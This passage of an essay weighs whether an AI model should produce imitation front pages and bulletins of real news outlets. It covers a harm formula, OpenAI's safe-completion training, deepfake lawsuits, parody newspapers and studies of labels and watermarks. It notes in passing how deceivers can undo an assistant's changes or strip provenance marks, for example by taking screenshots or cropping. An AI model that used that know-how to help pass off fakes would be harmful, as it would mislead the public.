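The left side is the benefit to honest users, averaged over all senders. The right side is the harm from deceivers that wouldn't have happened without the assistant. Askell and colleagues list similar factors for Claude to weigh, including how likely and severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether the user could get the same thing elsewhere. They leave the weighing to judgement rather than a formula.

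If b is 1, h is measured in multiples of an honest user's benefit. If p is 0.02 and u is 0.2, then 980 of every 1,000 senders are honest and gain 980 units in total. The other 20 each do harm h, and the assistant adds a fifth of that harm, or 4h in total. Helping is better as long as 4h is less than 980, so h must be below 245. If p is 0.3 instead, honest users gain 700 units, the assistant adds 60h of harm, and h must be below about 11.7. The proportion of deceivers is 15 times higher, but the tolerable harm is 21 times lower because there are also fewer honest users to benefit.

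Request A barely tests the formula because both h and u are close to zero. The essay has no masthead or byline, so a deceiver would have to add The Economist's name somewhere else. The absurd headline in request B keeps h low, since even a determined hoaxer could do little with a ban on Mondays. Changing it to "Mayor resigns" would raise h, and probably p, because the page would then be useful to people who want to mislead voters.

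Request C has a high h, since a false report of a dam failure could send frightened people onto the roads at night. But u depends on the medium and is close to zero for plain text. If u is 0.02, with p still at 0.02 and b at 1, the limit on h rises from 245 to 2,450. A clip with a correspondent's cloned voice would raise u and lower the limit. The benefit b may also be well above 1, since a realistic drill could save lives in a real flood.

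Several inputs are less favourable for Request D. The real bank and byline suggest a higher p, and b is low because an honest trainer loses little by using invented names. With p at 0.3, b at 0.2 and u at 0.2, the limit on h is about 2.3. The value of u might be far smaller, since anyone can alter a BBC page in a browser, but even at 0.02 the limit is only about 23. Most fakes probably attract little attention, but if one in a hundred set off withdrawals whose harm was 10,000 times an ordinary user's benefit, the average harm would be 100.

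The formula leaves out harm from honest users' requests. A picture of the county's bulletin could leak from the exercise and frighten people who don't know it's an exercise. If 1% of honest users' bulletins leaked and each did as much harm as a hoaxer's, the limit on h would drop from 245 to about 164, with p at 0.02, b at 1 and u at 0.2. Honest users' bulletins would then cause about a third of the harm, and even a perfect test of purpose wouldn't prevent that share.

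It also treats p as fixed, although p depends partly on the assistant's own policy. If one assistant became known for making convincing BBC pages while its competitors refused, deceivers would move to it. The developer might set its rule when 2% of senders were deceivers and find a year later that the figure was much higher. Estimating p would also require knowing what people did with the output, and the developer can't observe most of that.

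Adding up benefits and harms also leaves out who receives them. If a thousand users each gain a little from bylines that ruin one correspondent's reputation, the formula could still favour helping. It omits her consent, which matters most on the permission view. It also doesn't reduce the assistant's share of the blame when a user has lied to get help, whereas Askell and colleagues would.

Finally, it compares only two responses: helping everyone in full and refusing everyone. An assistant can often give an answer that keeps most of b and removes most of h, and OpenAI has tried to train its models to look for such answers.

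### Training an assistant to judge its own answer

Yuan and colleagues call this method "safe-completion". Older training taught models to judge whether a request was acceptable, then comply or refuse. Safe-completion training teaches them to consider whether their answer would be safe, so they rely less on guessing the user's intent.

The training has two stages. OpenAI first gives a reasoning model each prompt and the written safety rules for that type of request. The model works through the rules and writes an answer, and a second model discards the examples with unsafe answers. The model in training then learns from the remaining examples without seeing the rules, so it has to learn to recall and apply them itself. It learns to answer harmless questions fully, to give only general guidance where details would be dangerous, and to decline politely and suggest alternatives where even partial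 help would be unsafe.

In the next stage, the model writes answers, and each answer's score is its safety multiplied by its helpfulness, both rated from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer therefore scores zero however helpful it is. In a hypothetical example, a perfectly safe but curt refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 scores 0.1, while an equally safe refusal that offers a good alternative might score 0.6. The model learns to offer other help when it can't safely do what the user asked.

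OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The policy used to depend on whether the user seemed to be seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Purpose still matters only when a user clearly states an intention to cause harm. The model should then refuse even general information that it would give to others.

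To test the method, Yuan and colleagues generated four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. In the better controlled of their two comparisons, they trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version gave safer answers to "dual-use" prompts, where the user's intention was unclear, and was about as safe as the other version on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other version only refused.

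They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which had safe-completion training. GPT-5's safety was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may explain only part of this gain. GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious. Among its unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3.

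AI models did most of the grading, but the researchers also asked outside reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policies. In the comparison of the two smaller models, reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% of the answers from the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the other model's answer more helpful in 30%. Safety improved slightly while helpfulness improved a lot, which suggests that the usual trade-off between the two comes partly from how developers train models.

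These results may not carry over to fake news pages. OpenAI tested prompts about illicit activity, erotic content, hate speech and private information, but not imitation of news outlets. The danger of a fake page also depends less on detail. A model can make an answer about explosives less dangerous by leaving out the quantities, and still explain the chemistry, but people may believe a single sentence on a fake BBC page because it appears under the BBC's logo. A partial answer to a request for a news page would have to change the masthead, the byline or the claim.

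That would work fairly well for request D. The assistant could make a page from an invented broadcaster about an invented bank, and a trainer could still use it to show how a rumour spreads. The fraudster would find the same page nearly useless. The assistant wouldn't need to know which of them was asking, which is the main attraction of judging the output.

A developer who would rather have the assistant refuse request D outright can still improve the refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers the model towards explaining its refusals and offering constructive alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses. In practice, refusing this way may differ little from helping, since a refusal that offers to make the page with an invented bank gives the trainer much the same help one message later.

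Judging the output helps less with request B. Replacing the Times's masthead would make the page safer but spoil much of the joke, so the assistant still has to decide whether to make the page as requested. The absurd headline makes that decision easy, but with a plausible one like "Mayor resigns", the assistant would again have to guess the user's purpose.

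## The view that imitation should be allowed by default

Under the third view, the assistant should make the front page in request B even if the headline is "Mayor resigns". It should give the user the benefit of the doubt unless it has a specific reason to expect serious harm, and whoever publishes a fake should be responsible for it. Anyone can type a false BBC story in a word processor, and nobody blames the company that sold the software.

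### Who argues for it

Most of the argument comes from American free-speech lawsuits. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) against a California law on election deepfakes, the free-speech group FIRE and the think tank TechFreedom compare AI with earlier inventions, including the printing press, which rulers tried to suppress, and the telegraph, which critics called "too fast for the truth". They also argue that no evidence shows deepfakes having a meaningful effect on American elections, and that the proper remedy for false speech is true speech.

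Satirists and technology companies make similar arguments. In the same case, Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) defends the Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Rumble, a video platform that removes posts promoting racism or violence but doesn't police its users' political speech. Elon Musk, whose company makes the assistant Grok, has said that "parody is legal in America", which Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* quotes with approval. On Techdirt's *deepfakes* page, the blogger Mike Masnick objects to European rules on marking AI output, arguing that they target a threat that "never really materialized" and mostly burden people who use the technology properly.

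None of them was writing about when an assistant should refuse to imitate a newspaper. The First Amendment protects free speech in the United States only from government restriction, so OpenAI is free to turn down a request for a fake front page. FIRE and TechFreedom even defend private platforms' right to decide what they host, and a developer could claim much the same freedom for its assistant. The case for a permissive assistant therefore has to rest on what people lose when it refuses.

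### Three imitation newspapers

In 1978, a strike stopped The New York Times from publishing for almost three months. During the strike, a group including the writer George Plimpton and the humorist Tony Hendra published Not The New York Times, a parody that closely copied the paper's look. Two popes had died that year, and the parody's front page announced the death of a third. It probably fooled hardly anyone, because the title showed that it wasn't the real paper and New Yorkers knew the Times was on strike.

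In 2008, thirty years after the parody Not The New York Times, activists handed out thousands of copies of an imitation New York Times with the headline "Iraq War Ends". According to Poynter (2019), they did so at Grand Central Terminal and elsewhere in New York, and in five other cities. A matching website carried the stories. The Yes Men, a group known for political hoaxes, helped. The organisers claimed to have printed 1.2 million copies, a figure to treat with caution because it came from the people behind the hoax. The date printed just above the headline was several months in the future, so readers could check it and discover that the paper was fake. The Times called it an obvious fake and said it was finding out more.

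The closest copy appeared in Washington on January 16, 2019, when commuters received what looked like The Washington Post, printed on real newsprint, with the headline "UNPRESIDENTED" and a story that President Trump had left office. *Prank Group Distributes Fake Washington Post* gives a print run of 25,000, according to one of the edition's authors, while The Conversation estimates that about 10,000 copies reached the public. The eight pages contained clues that the edition was fake. It was dated May 1, it reported that Trump had left his resignation on a napkin, and Snopes found a story inside headed "Fictional Washington Post Eerily Predicted Real Events".

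Any confusion was probably brief. The Post disowned the papers on Twitter early that morning, as Fortune (2019) reported, and the Yes Men took credit before noon. The copycat website went offline in the afternoon, according to SFGate. It is not known how many people believed the paper in the meantime. A friend's tweet in WUWF's (2019) report suggests that one woman who received a copy at Union Station recognised it as a fake, but a single case is weak evidence. The Post took the imitation more seriously than the Times had in 2008. Its spokeswoman said in *'Unpresidented'* that the Post was "deeply concerned about the confusion it causes among readers" and wanted to stop the misuse of its trademarks.

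An assistant that allows imitation by default would have helped with the 2019 paper. Under the permission view, an assistant would have refused, since the Post objected. The outcome is less certain under the purpose view. The makers wanted commuters to believe the headline for a moment and put no label on it, so a cautious assistant might have taken them for hoaxers.

A refusal wouldn't have stopped the Yes Men, who had writers, designers and the money to print thousands of newspapers, but it would be more likely to stop someone with the same idea and no budget. Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, argues that AI could "unleash an explosion in creative expression" by lowering the barriers to making things. He adds that it increases the risks from misinformation. The fraudster behind request D, for example, also saves the cost of a designer.

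### The Onion's defence of the straight face

The Onion, a satirical newspaper, made the best-known defence of unlabelled parody in a 2022 brief to the US Supreme Court. The case concerned Anthony Novak, who in 2016 made a Facebook page imitating the Parma, Ohio, police department's page. One post announced a plan to starve homeless people out of the city by banning residents from feeding them. Cleveland Scene reports that Novak spent four days in jail. A jury acquitted him and he sued, but ABA Journal's *Claiming to have 4.3 trillion readers, the Onion supports parodist* explains that an appeals court ruled that the police had qualified immunity. Qualified immunity protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right.

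The Onion opened by claiming 4.3 trillion readers, in the solemn tone of a real legal filing, so the brief was itself a parody of one. Its argument ran roughly as follows:

1. A parody first leads readers to think they are seeing the real thing, such as a news report or a police notice. They then notice that something is wrong and laugh, partly at themselves. "Without the capacity to fool someone, parody is functionally useless," The Onion wrote.
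2. Copying a form exposes its habits. A ridiculous claim in the flat prose of a news report shows how much authority readers give to the prose alone.
3. Some people will miss the joke. In 2012, The Onion named Kim Jong-un the sexiest man alive, and Chinese state media repeated the story as fact. The law should ask what a reasonable reader would understand, and a reasonable reader can recognise parody without a disclaimer.
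4. A disclaimer at the top removes the first step. If readers know from the start that the story is false, they never have the moment of belief that the joke depends on.
5. Police therefore shouldn't be able to prosecute someone for telling a joke with a straight face.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, so the brief changed nothing for Novak.

The argument explains why a label can damage a parody, but it doesn't show that parodists need another outlet's masthead. The Onion and the Babylon Bee imitate newspapers in general. The Onion publishes under its own name, and readers who know the name need no other warning. The Yes Men gave readers no such warning, and their joke depended on leaving it out, because "Trump leaves office" would not have surprised anyone who read it in The Onion.

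Novak's own conduct also fits poorly with The Onion's argument. When the real department warned the public about his page, he copied the warning onto it, and he deleted comments pointing out that the page was fake. He may have thought this made the joke better, but a parodist, unlike a fraudster, normally wants the audience to work out the truth. An assistant can look for signs of that intent in the work itself. The 2019 Post had its napkin and its impossible date, whereas the bank page in request D contains nothing that would help a reader recognize it as fake.

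### California's election deepfake laws

Courts have since considered similar arguments about AI. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom condemned the video and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. The Babylon Bee, Rumble and Musk's social network X later also challenged the laws.

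The first law, AB 2839, let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue whoever distributed it. The law covered digitally made or altered audio and video that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record and that was likely to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in an election. Satire and parody were exempt only if they carried a notice that the content had been manipulated.

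Judge John Mendez blocked the law provisionally in October 2024 and ruled it unconstitutional in August 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). He applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a restriction on speech serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. California met the first requirement. Mendez accepted evidence that political deepfakes can affect how people vote and whether they trust the result, and he cited robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice that told New Hampshire voters to stay home. The ruling therefore doesn't support FIRE and TechFreedom's claim that deepfakes have done little harm.

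California failed the second half of the test because it had other remedies. Mendez pointed to existing defamation, privacy and copyright laws, and to fact-checking and public education. He suggested that a narrower law might survive, such as one limited to false statements about when and where to vote, or one that only candidates who had suffered actual harm could use.

Mendez largely agreed with the satirists about labels, writing that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke." Part of the problem was size, since the required notice would often have filled the whole screen. But he also refused to save the rule by removing the size requirement, because the rule would then have singled out satire while leaving more harmful deception unlabelled. Kohls had voluntarily labelled his Harris video as parody, so he evidently didn't think every label ruins a joke. His lawsuit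 was about who decides on the label and how large it must be. An assistant that suggests a small "parody" line, which the user can remove, is much less restrictive than California's rule would have been.

To win, the satirists also had to concede that their videos could fool people. California argued that the videos were obvious jokes, so the law did not cover them. Mendez disagreed because ordinary people had mistaken some of them for real. His ruling therefore protects parody that deceives some of its audience, and it does not support the idea that good parody never deceives anyone.

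The order stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against the people and companies named in the suit, but not against anyone else. Laws in other states have also been challenged. In September 2026, a federal judge found that a Montana law requiring disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI content was likely unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A month earlier, the Babylon Bee had sued New Mexico over a similar rule for satire. It complained in The New York Sun's *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire* (2026) that a compulsory label "spoils the joke".

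The second California law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content after users reported it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on a different ground, Section 230, the federal law that prevents states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Mendez didn't decide whether AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that California appealed in September 2025 and in January 2026 asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate the law. The plaintiffs filed their answers in March. The questions they list for the court all concern AB 2655, so the ruling against compulsory parody labels isn't at issue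 in that appeal.

### Who answers for a fake

The existing remedies Mendez lists depend on someone finding the person who published the fake and taking them to court. That was easy with the Yes Men, who took credit within hours, but it would have been much harder with the Russian campaign that put NewsGuard's logo on invented videos. A rule that relies on the publisher's responsibility therefore works best against people who identify themselves, who are also the least likely to be committing fraud.

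An assistant's developer isn't automatically responsible for a fraud because the fraudster can't be caught, just as a papermaker isn't responsible for a forgery because the forger can't be caught. But an assistant is more involved than a papermaker, since it reads the request and writes the false story itself. It may be closer to a print shop whose owner reads each order. Most people would expect that owner to print the Yes Men's newspaper and to refuse to print forged bank notices.

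American courts haven't settled how far the developer of an AI system is responsible for what people do with it. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks a pending case about AI-made nude images may decide what state of mind an AI company must have to be liable. The Ninth Circuit held in a ruling on hacking that a person, not an AI agent, is the one who accesses a computer. Masnick, who discusses the ruling on Techdirt's *9th circuit* page, writes that "the challenging part is figuring out which person."

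Counterspeech, the other remedy, needs time to work. FIRE and TechFreedom quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that the answer to falsehood is more speech "if there be time", and that "only an emergency can justify repression." The Post had time in 2019 because the fake was absurd and a few hours of confusion did little damage, but a bank whose customers are already queuing to withdraw their money may not. Brandeis's argument, the best-known statement of the free-speech position, thus leaves room for an assistant to refuse the fakes most likely to do harm before anyone can correct them.

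### One parodist and millions of users

The comparison with parodists has another weakness. George Plimpton and his friends made one newspaper, and anyone who disliked it knew who was responsible. An assistant serves millions of people, so a permissive rule could produce thousands of imitation front pages a day, most of them by unknown people.

Defenders can reply that a fake page doesn't automatically find readers. The Yes Men printed 25,000 newspapers and seem to have handed out fewer than half. Most pages people make with an assistant probably go to a few friends or to nobody. Those posted publicly compete for the same limited attention, so ten times as many fakes wouldn't necessarily fool ten times as many people.

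This is a good reply for political hoaxes, which need a large audience, but a weaker one for fraud. A swindler who sends a fake BBC page to 50 customers of one bank doesn't have to compete for attention in news feeds, and may profit if only one of them believes it. Because the pages are cheap to produce, the swindler can also make a separate one for every bank in the country.

Scale also makes wrongful refusals do more harm. When one printer turned down a pamphlet, the author could try another. If a few companies write the rules for the assistants that most people use, a refusal to imitate the Times affects everyone who wants to parody it with those assistants at once. Parodists can still use ordinary design software or a more permissive model, but hoaxers have the same alternatives.

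### Applying it to the requests

Requests A and B are simple under this view. The assistant writes the essay on water prices and makes the front page about Mondays without asking the Times or adding a label. It also writes the BBC bulletin in request C, because a flood exercise is a plausible reason and nothing in the request suggests a different one. If the user asked for a version without the word "exercise" to post in a local Facebook group during a storm, the assistant would have a specific reason to refuse.

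People who hold this view disagree about Request D. Someone who takes the printing-press comparison literally would have the assistant make the page, since the user hasn't mentioned fraud. A more moderate defender would have it refuse, because a false report about a real bank is a specific reason to expect serious harm. If the user then explained that the page was for security training, the same defender would probably give them the benefit of the doubt, so an invented explanation could work as well under this view as under the purpose view.

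## The view that assistants should help but change the output

Under the fourth view, a hoaxer gains little by inventing an explanation, because the assistant gives the hoaxer and the honest planner the same altered answer. Anyone who makes request C gets a realistic bulletin about the dam from a fictional broadcaster. The planner can use it to run the drill, but the hoaxer still has to turn it into a BBC bulletin.

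### Six possible changes

An assistant can make any of these changes alone or combine them.

| Change | Honest uses that survive | What a deceiver must do to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented outlet | Drills, fiction, most lessons, satire of the news in general | Put in the real name and logo wherever the invented ones appear |
| No real byline | Almost everything except parody of a particular journalist | Type in a name, or clone a face or voice for a clip |
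| Text instead of a finished screenshot | Scripts, drafts, bulletins for someone to read aloud | Build the page or record the broadcast |
| Visible label inside the image | Lessons, drills with forewarned participants, much parody | Crop it out or paint over it |
| Plainly absurd claim | Parody | Write a believable headline |
| Provenance mark | All of them, since viewers don't notice it | Take a screenshot to lose the metadata, and damage the picture enough to destroy any watermark |

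Using an invented outlet is usually a stronger remedy than labeling an imitation of a real one. If the assistant makes a BBC page with "EXERCISE" across the top, anyone can crop out the label and have a nearly finished fake. A deceiver who crops out an invented logo still has to add the BBC's. A label is more useful when an honest user needs the real masthead.

Neither change will stop a determined person, since a second AI tool may swap the logo in a finished picture. In the earlier calculation, the changes reduce u, the share of the harm that the assistant adds, but not to zero. The assistant also has to stick to them. A user who accepts a page from an invented network and then asks for the BBC's logo "to make it more realistic" is making the original request in two steps.

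Honest users lose little when an assistant leaves out a real journalist's byline. A flood drill, for example, works just as well with an invented correspondent. Leaving out the byline also does little to stop deceivers, since they can type in the name themselves. Leaving a real correspondent out of a video clip hinders them more, because they would have to find another tool that will clone the person's face and voice.

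Invented newspaper names need checking because thousands of local papers exist, many of them called the Herald or the Tribune. An assistant that makes up a plausible name could easily pick one that belongs to a small, real paper.

### How emergency exercises simulate the news

Emergency planners were inventing news outlets well before ChatGPT existed. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wrote news reports for a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their response to a disaster. In its *Maximum of Maximums Table Top Exercise (TTX) Script* (2013), the fictional Virtual News Network (VNN) reports on a hurricane that has killed more than 8,000 people. An earthquake then strikes near Puerto Rico and causes a tsunami.

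The reports are realistic because they imitate the confusion of live news. The anchor breaks off an interview when the control room tells her about the earthquake, and she warns viewers that the information is unconfirmed. A correspondent in San Juan sends text messages until the phone network fails. The anchor is Jeanne Meserve, a former CNN correspondent who appears under her own name. FEMA used a real journalist's name with her participation and didn't use a real outlet's name.

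"This is a FEMA Exercise" scrolls across the bottom of the screen throughout the broadcast. Another VNN script, FEMA's *Hurricane Video #3*, opens with the on-screen title "Exercise Exercise Exercise," which military and emergency radio operators also use to open drill messages. The ticker is harder to remove than an opening title, because someone would have to crop or cover the bottom of every frame instead of just trimming the start of the clip. But a screenshot might catch only part of a scrolling message, so a fixed label would be better for a still image.

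Exercise staff can also control who sees the material. Former reporters at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produce simulated radio, print and broadcast stories for exercises and deliver them through a secure online system (Argonne, 2025).

Mock news made for a closed audience can still reach outsiders. In July 2009, the Department of Homeland Security ran a five-day anti-terrorism drill that included an internal mock newscast. A man in West Palm Beach, Florida, somehow saw part of it, became alarmed and called the authorities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Times Wire Reports*. The drill was unusually large and involved agencies in Canada, Mexico, Britain and Australia, according to TV Technology's *Florida Viewer Duped by Fake News*. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to label a bulletin even when only participants are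 supposed to see it.

A label in advance would defeat some exercises, such as phishing drills, in which a company sends its own staff a fake email to see who clicks on it. These emails often copy real brands because fraudsters do, and the company typically explains the test on the page that opens after a click. The bank's security trainer could similarly link to an invented outlet's page that reveals the exercise when an employee opens it. However, someone who received only a screenshot of the email or the link would never see the explanation.

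Media-literacy lessons can often leave the outlet unnamed. In one scenario from Checkology, a news-literacy site for schools, "a national television news outlet" reports that the Coast Guard is firing at a vessel on the Ohio River. Other outlets repeat the story before the Coast Guard explains that it was a training exercise. Pupils can practise judging an early report without knowing which network broadcast it. A lesson on spotting fake BBC pages would need the BBC's design, but the assistant could put a label across the middle of the page, where cropping it out would ruin the picture.

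### The BBC bulletin that escaped

A video made for a test in 2016 used BBC News branding, and its disclaimers were easy to remove. In it, a presenter reports a clash between Russian and NATO forces near Latvia and later announces that nuclear bombs have exploded at a NATO headquarters in Brussels and an American base in Germany.

The presenter, an actor named Mark Ryes, told the BBC that a company called Benchmarking Assessment Group had made the video as a psychometric test to see how its clients would react in a disaster. Ryes recorded his part in front of a green screen and was not involved in the editing.

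On YouTube, the video was labelled a "fictional dramatisation" and had a description telling viewers not to panic. But according to Snopes, most people who came across the footage in April 2018 saw an edited copy without these warnings. It spread widely on WhatsApp. On April 19, the BBC's press team announced that the clip was fake and "does not come from the BBC". Check Your Fact's *Did BBC News Broadcast This Video Warning Of A Nuclear Attack?* (2022) reproduces the statement. Some people had also used the company's videos as a prank, to convince relatives that a world war had begun.

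The clip returned in January 2022, as Russian troops were massing near Ukraine, with the new caption "British National Emergency 20/01/22". BOOM's *BBC Report On Nuclear Attack On NATO HQ By Russia Is Fictional* (2022) traces copies on Facebook in Nigeria to the original 55-minute video. Dubawa, a West African fact-checking organisation, found a 2018 YouTube repost whose caption explained that the broadcast was fictional, but that explanation was also missing from the copies in circulation.

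Ryes maintained that the video didn't even look like a genuine BBC report. A regular BBC viewer might have agreed, but people who received a few minutes of it on a phone had less evidence to judge by.

The BBC's name may have made the clients' reactions more lifelike, but the company could have tested them with an invented network. A hoaxer would then have had to replace that network's logo in every shot. If the date of the exercise had appeared in the picture itself, it would have contradicted the 2022 caption. A notice in a video's description doesn't hinder a hoaxer in either way, because it isn't copied with the file.

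### Whether readers recognise satire

A plainly absurd claim is the least intrusive safeguard for parody, since the joke usually needs one anyway. But some readers take satire literally. In 2019, the communication researchers R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen surveyed more than 800 Americans every two weeks for six months about 120 widely shared falsehoods. Of the 23 that came from the Babylon Bee, at least 15% of Republicans judged each of eight to be "definitely true", the researchers report in Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real*. Democrats more often fell for The Onion. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, a White House counsellor, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

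Fewer people believed the average satirical claim. In *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, Poulsen, Bond and Garrett analysed the answers of 480 members of the panel. On average, 7% called a claim based on satire definitely true, compared with 9% for other falsehoods. Some of them probably didn't believe what they said. In a separate survey, about 4% gave the same answer for false statements that the researchers had made up, often perhaps because the statement suited their party. The share who sincerely and confidently believe a typical satirical claim may therefore be closer to 3%, although the figure for the most widely believed claim was about 16%.

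These figures don't measure how many people would fall for a mock front page. Participants read a one-sentence summary of each claim, without the article, the jokes or the name of the site. People who hear a satirical story retold as fact get roughly the same information, and a label on the original page wouldn't help them. A real masthead might also fool more people than the Babylon Bee's own name does.

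Popularity also seems to matter. People were generally less likely to believe satirical claims than other falsehoods, but that difference disappeared for stories with around 50,000 or more likes, shares and comments on Facebook. Poulsen and colleagues couldn't tell whether attention made the claims more believable or believable claims attracted more attention.

Some jokes are much easier to spot than others. The Babylon Bee once reported that Donald Trump had put Joe Biden in charge of airport security because of his skill at unwanted physical contact. The Onion quoted John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, describing an attack on two Saudi oil tankers as "an attack on all Americans", which he could plausibly have said. An assistant can rely on readers to see that a ban on Mondays is a joke, but not that a slightly exaggerated quotation from a politician is one.

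Labels help readers recognise satire. According to Ohio State University's *Garrett and Poulsen Publish "Flagging Facebook Falsehoods"* (2019), people in two studies by Garrett and Poulsen were more likely to think an inaccurate Facebook post was false if it was labelled as humour than if the label cited fact-checkers. They were also less likely to share stories labelled as satire. Poulsen and colleagues give a plausible reason, that a correction works better when it explains why someone might have made the mistake.

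One objection is that labels spoil jokes, as The Onion told the Supreme Court. Garrett, Bond and Poulsen (2019), in *Maybe you know that article is satire*, acknowledge that a label may seem to "take the sting out of the joke", but recommend it as the most effective remedy they know. A label can also be part of the joke, as it was when the parodists of 1978 put theirs in the title, *Not The New York Times*.

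The fact-checking site Lead Stories doesn't require a disclaimer to classify something as satire, but its *Satire Policy* says a clear one can help in doubtful cases because a reasonable reader would see it too. An assistant could likewise suggest a label and let the user decline it when the claim is absurd enough. This approach would still spoil some parodies. A changed masthead or a prominent label would have ruined the Yes Men's parody of the Washington Post, so they would have had to finish the page themselves.

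### What an "AI-generated" label does

An "AI-generated" label has weaker effects than a satire label, and it tells readers only how a story was made, not why it is false. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts that combined true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong. When a false claim came with an AI image, participants correctly rejected it 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it didn't.

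That small gain had a cost. People who saw labels were more likely to reject true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. They appear to have treated the label as a verdict on the claim. The researchers also measured each person's ability to tell true claims from false ones:

sensitivity = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

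Here z converts a share into its position on a standard bell curve. A score of zero means the person accepts true and false claims equally often. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made people very slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones.

Experiments with labels on text have had mixed results. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of participants who saw a label naming an AI or human author believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the messages changed their views on four policy proposals. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of UK adults considered an article less accurate when it had an AI label. Lin and Zhang tested science posts on 433 people and found that the label made correct posts seem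 less credible and false ones more credible.

An assistant should choose the words of a label with care, because a reader who sees "AI-generated" on a BBC page might conclude that the BBC had used AI to make the graphic. The label "EXERCISE: no dam has failed" is less likely to be misread that way.

The results also lend some support to a second objection, that an unlabelled fake will seem more credible once people are used to seeing labels. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) investigate this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, using Instagram-style posts in Germany. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a version of this effect, in which participants became more willing to believe false claims beside unlabelled, human-made photographs. An unlabelled spoof of a BBC page could likewise seem more credible.

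This objection is a reason not to rely on labels alone, but a weak reason for an assistant to leave them off. One assistant's labels barely affect what people expect across the internet, while leaving them off would give deceivers a page they could use as is. The objection also doesn't apply to invented outlets, because seeing a made-up name like VNN on a flood bulletin doesn't give readers a reason to trust the next page with a BBC logo.

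### Provenance marks after reposting

A provenance mark doesn't interfere with a joke or a drill, but it protects people only if other software detects it and displays a warning. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested this in September for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). They used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Although 15 of the files contained detectable marks, the platforms had labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads a day later. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, while X labelled 7 of 17. Instagram and X labelled both OpenAI's picture and its video, but TikTok labelled neither.

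The researchers then downloaded the posts and checked the files again. Most of the original marks were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect their own. Metadata is particularly fragile, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that a screenshot removes a C2PA record. An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself, which probably explains why it lasts longer. Still, a watermark can survive a platform's routine processing more easily than a deliberate attempt to destroy it. And a person who receives the picture on WhatsApp will only think of using a checker if they are already suspicious.

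Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 public posts, most of them found by searching for subjects such as floods, war and elections. Only 33% of the deepfakes they identified had a label from the platform, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Instagram and YouTube put some of their labels in the post's description, which viewers had to open to see them.

Visible watermarks are easier for people to notice but also easy to remove. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, a NewsGuard test of detection tools, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) cropped the watermark from images they had edited with Gemini. Detection tools estimate from the image itself whether AI made it, so they are the fallback once labels and marks are gone.

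The test used 15 real photographs related to the war between the United States and Iran. Five detectors classified real photographs as AI-generated 13.33% of the time, and one of them, ScamAI, got six of the 15 wrong. Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes with the real photographs, but they were the worst at spotting versions that AI had altered to change the meaning, and Sightengine caught only five of those 15. At least one detector disagreed with the others on 35 of the full set of 45 images, which also included lightly retouched versions.

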